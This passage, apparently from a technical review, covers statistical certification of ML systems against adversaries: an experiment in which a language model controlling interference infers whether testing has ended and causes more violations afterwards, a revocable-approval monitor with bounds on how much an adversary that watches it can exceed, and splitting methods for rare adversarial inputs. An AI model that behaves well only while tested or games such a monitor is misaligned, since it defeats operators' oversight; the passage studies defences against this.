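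These certificates were very weak. They ruled out only failure rates of 0.88 or higher, and three clean runs were enough to get one. Singh calls this a diagnostic setting and doesn't propose it as a safety threshold. The bound holds for any test, but the experiments don't show how well an adversary would do if it had to stay inactive through thousands of runs.

Keeping the certificate secret helps only partly. In another experiment, a language model controlled the interference and received only a noisy hint before each task about whether the test was over. On average, it estimated the probability that the test had ended at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per series of tasks, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. This difference is less certain than it looks, because it falls to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero, under the least favourable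 assumption about runs with no defined outcome.

### Monitoring after approval

The remedy is to keep testing during use and to make approval revocable. Singh's monitor starts from a reference failure rate p₀ that a clean system should not exceed. After t uses with K failures, it computes a mixture likelihood ratio,

M = average over r of (r/p₀)^K · ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K),

where r takes H evenly spaced values between p₀ and 1. The operator withdraws approval for good as soon as M reaches 1/α. With p₀ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, three failures in the first three uses give M ≈ 39, which is above 20 and ends the deployment.

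A clean system whose failure rate never exceeds p₀ loses its approval with probability at most α. For an attacked system, the number of failures above p₀ per use is at most

√( (H/2) · (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)) ) + 1,

if H is at least 8. This limit holds in every possible run, even against an adversary that knows the rule and watches M. The table gives it for p₀ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, next to the expected excess if nobody monitors the system and the failure rate rises to 0.9.

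| Uses H | Excess failures without monitoring | Limit with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 258 |

Using many values of r matters because a monitor with only one can miss a moderate rise in the failure rate indefinitely, in which case the excess may grow in proportion to H.

In a live trial of 48 deployments with 24 tasks each, the adversary knew the rule and saw the current value of M. The monitor cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, and a monitor with a single value of r cut it to 4.71. Neither raised a false alarm in 48 deployments without interference. Much of the first monitor's reduction came from ending the service early, which lowered the average number of tasks carried out from 24 to 12.21. Violations per task carried out fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

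Setting p₀ above the clean failure rate also leaves room for harm. If the clean rate is 0.1 and p₀ is 0.2, an adversary can add about 100 failures per 1,000 uses before the limit in the table applies. Monitoring also requires a trustworthy label for every use. This is feasible for bank transfers, which either break a rule or don't, but the operator of an image generator would have to produce extra pictures for each prompt or collect complaints to get labels.

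### Failures too rare to sample

Some applications tolerate only very low failure rates. With plain sampling, certifying at the 5% level that fewer than one perturbation in a billion is adversarial takes about three billion draws without a failure. Multilevel splitting estimates such small probabilities by breaking them into a product of larger ones.

The method needs a score s that measures how close a perturbation comes to failure. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues use the raw score of the best wrong label minus that of the correct one, so s is negative for a harmless perturbation and reaches zero when the label is about to change. The quantity they estimate is the adversarial share, 1 − R. With their usual settings, the procedure is:

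1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from P and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. The acceptance rule (Metropolis–Hastings) keeps the copies distributed like draws from P that reach the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new perturbations until the level reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that reached each level.

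An invented example shows how the estimate shrinks:

| Round | Level for s | Share reaching it | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −4.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −2.6 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.00003 |

The number of rounds in splitting grows only with the logarithm of the rarity of failures. Each round takes about 10 million runs of the network, so plain sampling would work as well when the share of failing inputs is 0.00003. When the share is 10⁻¹², splitting needs roughly 120 million runs, while plain sampling needs a trillion to find one failure on average.

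If no adversarial perturbation exists, the levels never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero once the estimate drops below a chosen minimum. This early stop saves computation but has no associated error probability.

Splitting was tested on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. Formal verification had already established whether each property held. Splitting found a violation in all 172 cases where one existed and reported none in the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

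Any adversarial perturbation that splitting finds proves that one exists, but the estimated share is not guaranteed to be accurate. The estimate is unbiased only if step 4 produces perfect samples, and in practice the copies remain correlated with the samples they were copied from. If the failures sit in a small isolated region where the score rises abruptly, all the copies may move towards a different region and miss them. The tester gets no warning when this happens and no bound on its probability. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever both methods were feasible, but splitting is most useful where plain sampling is infeasible and the estimates cannot be checked this way.

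Splitting also needs a graded score rather than a yes/no label. For typos in prompts, it could use the drop in CLIP score, but each evaluation would require dozens of images and still be noisy.

### An error level for splitting

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test with a stated error level. The test keeps N perturbations. At each step it replaces the one with the lowest score with a copy of one of the others, and moves the copy until it is a fresh draw above that score. If a share p of all perturbations is adversarial, the number of replacements before all N are adversarial has a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p). The test certifies that p is below a critical value if some of the N are still not adversarial after a fixed number of steps.

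With N = 2 and a critical value of 10⁻³⁰, the mean number of steps is 138 if p equals that value. Allowing 167 steps keeps the probability of a false certificate within 1%. At 40 moves per replacement, 167 steps take about 6,700 runs of the network. The test can stop earlier without a certificate if both perturbations become adversarial.

The 1% figure depends on the assumption that each replacement is an independent draw, which is true only in the limit of infinitely many moves. Tit and colleagues compared the test with a formal verifier on 225 properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 that the verifier had found unsafe. The researchers attribute the 9 errors to a critical value that was still too high. All decisions were identical in ten repeated runs, so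 chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the violations are rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰, in which case the certificates are correct as statements about p, or the moves consistently failed to reach them.

In experiments with handwritten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.1, a formal method proved that 22% of the images had no adversarial example, while the splitting test certified 85% at a critical value of 10⁻³⁵. The 63% that only the splitting test certified may be completely safe, or they may have adversarial examples that random noise would practically never produce but an attacker might find.
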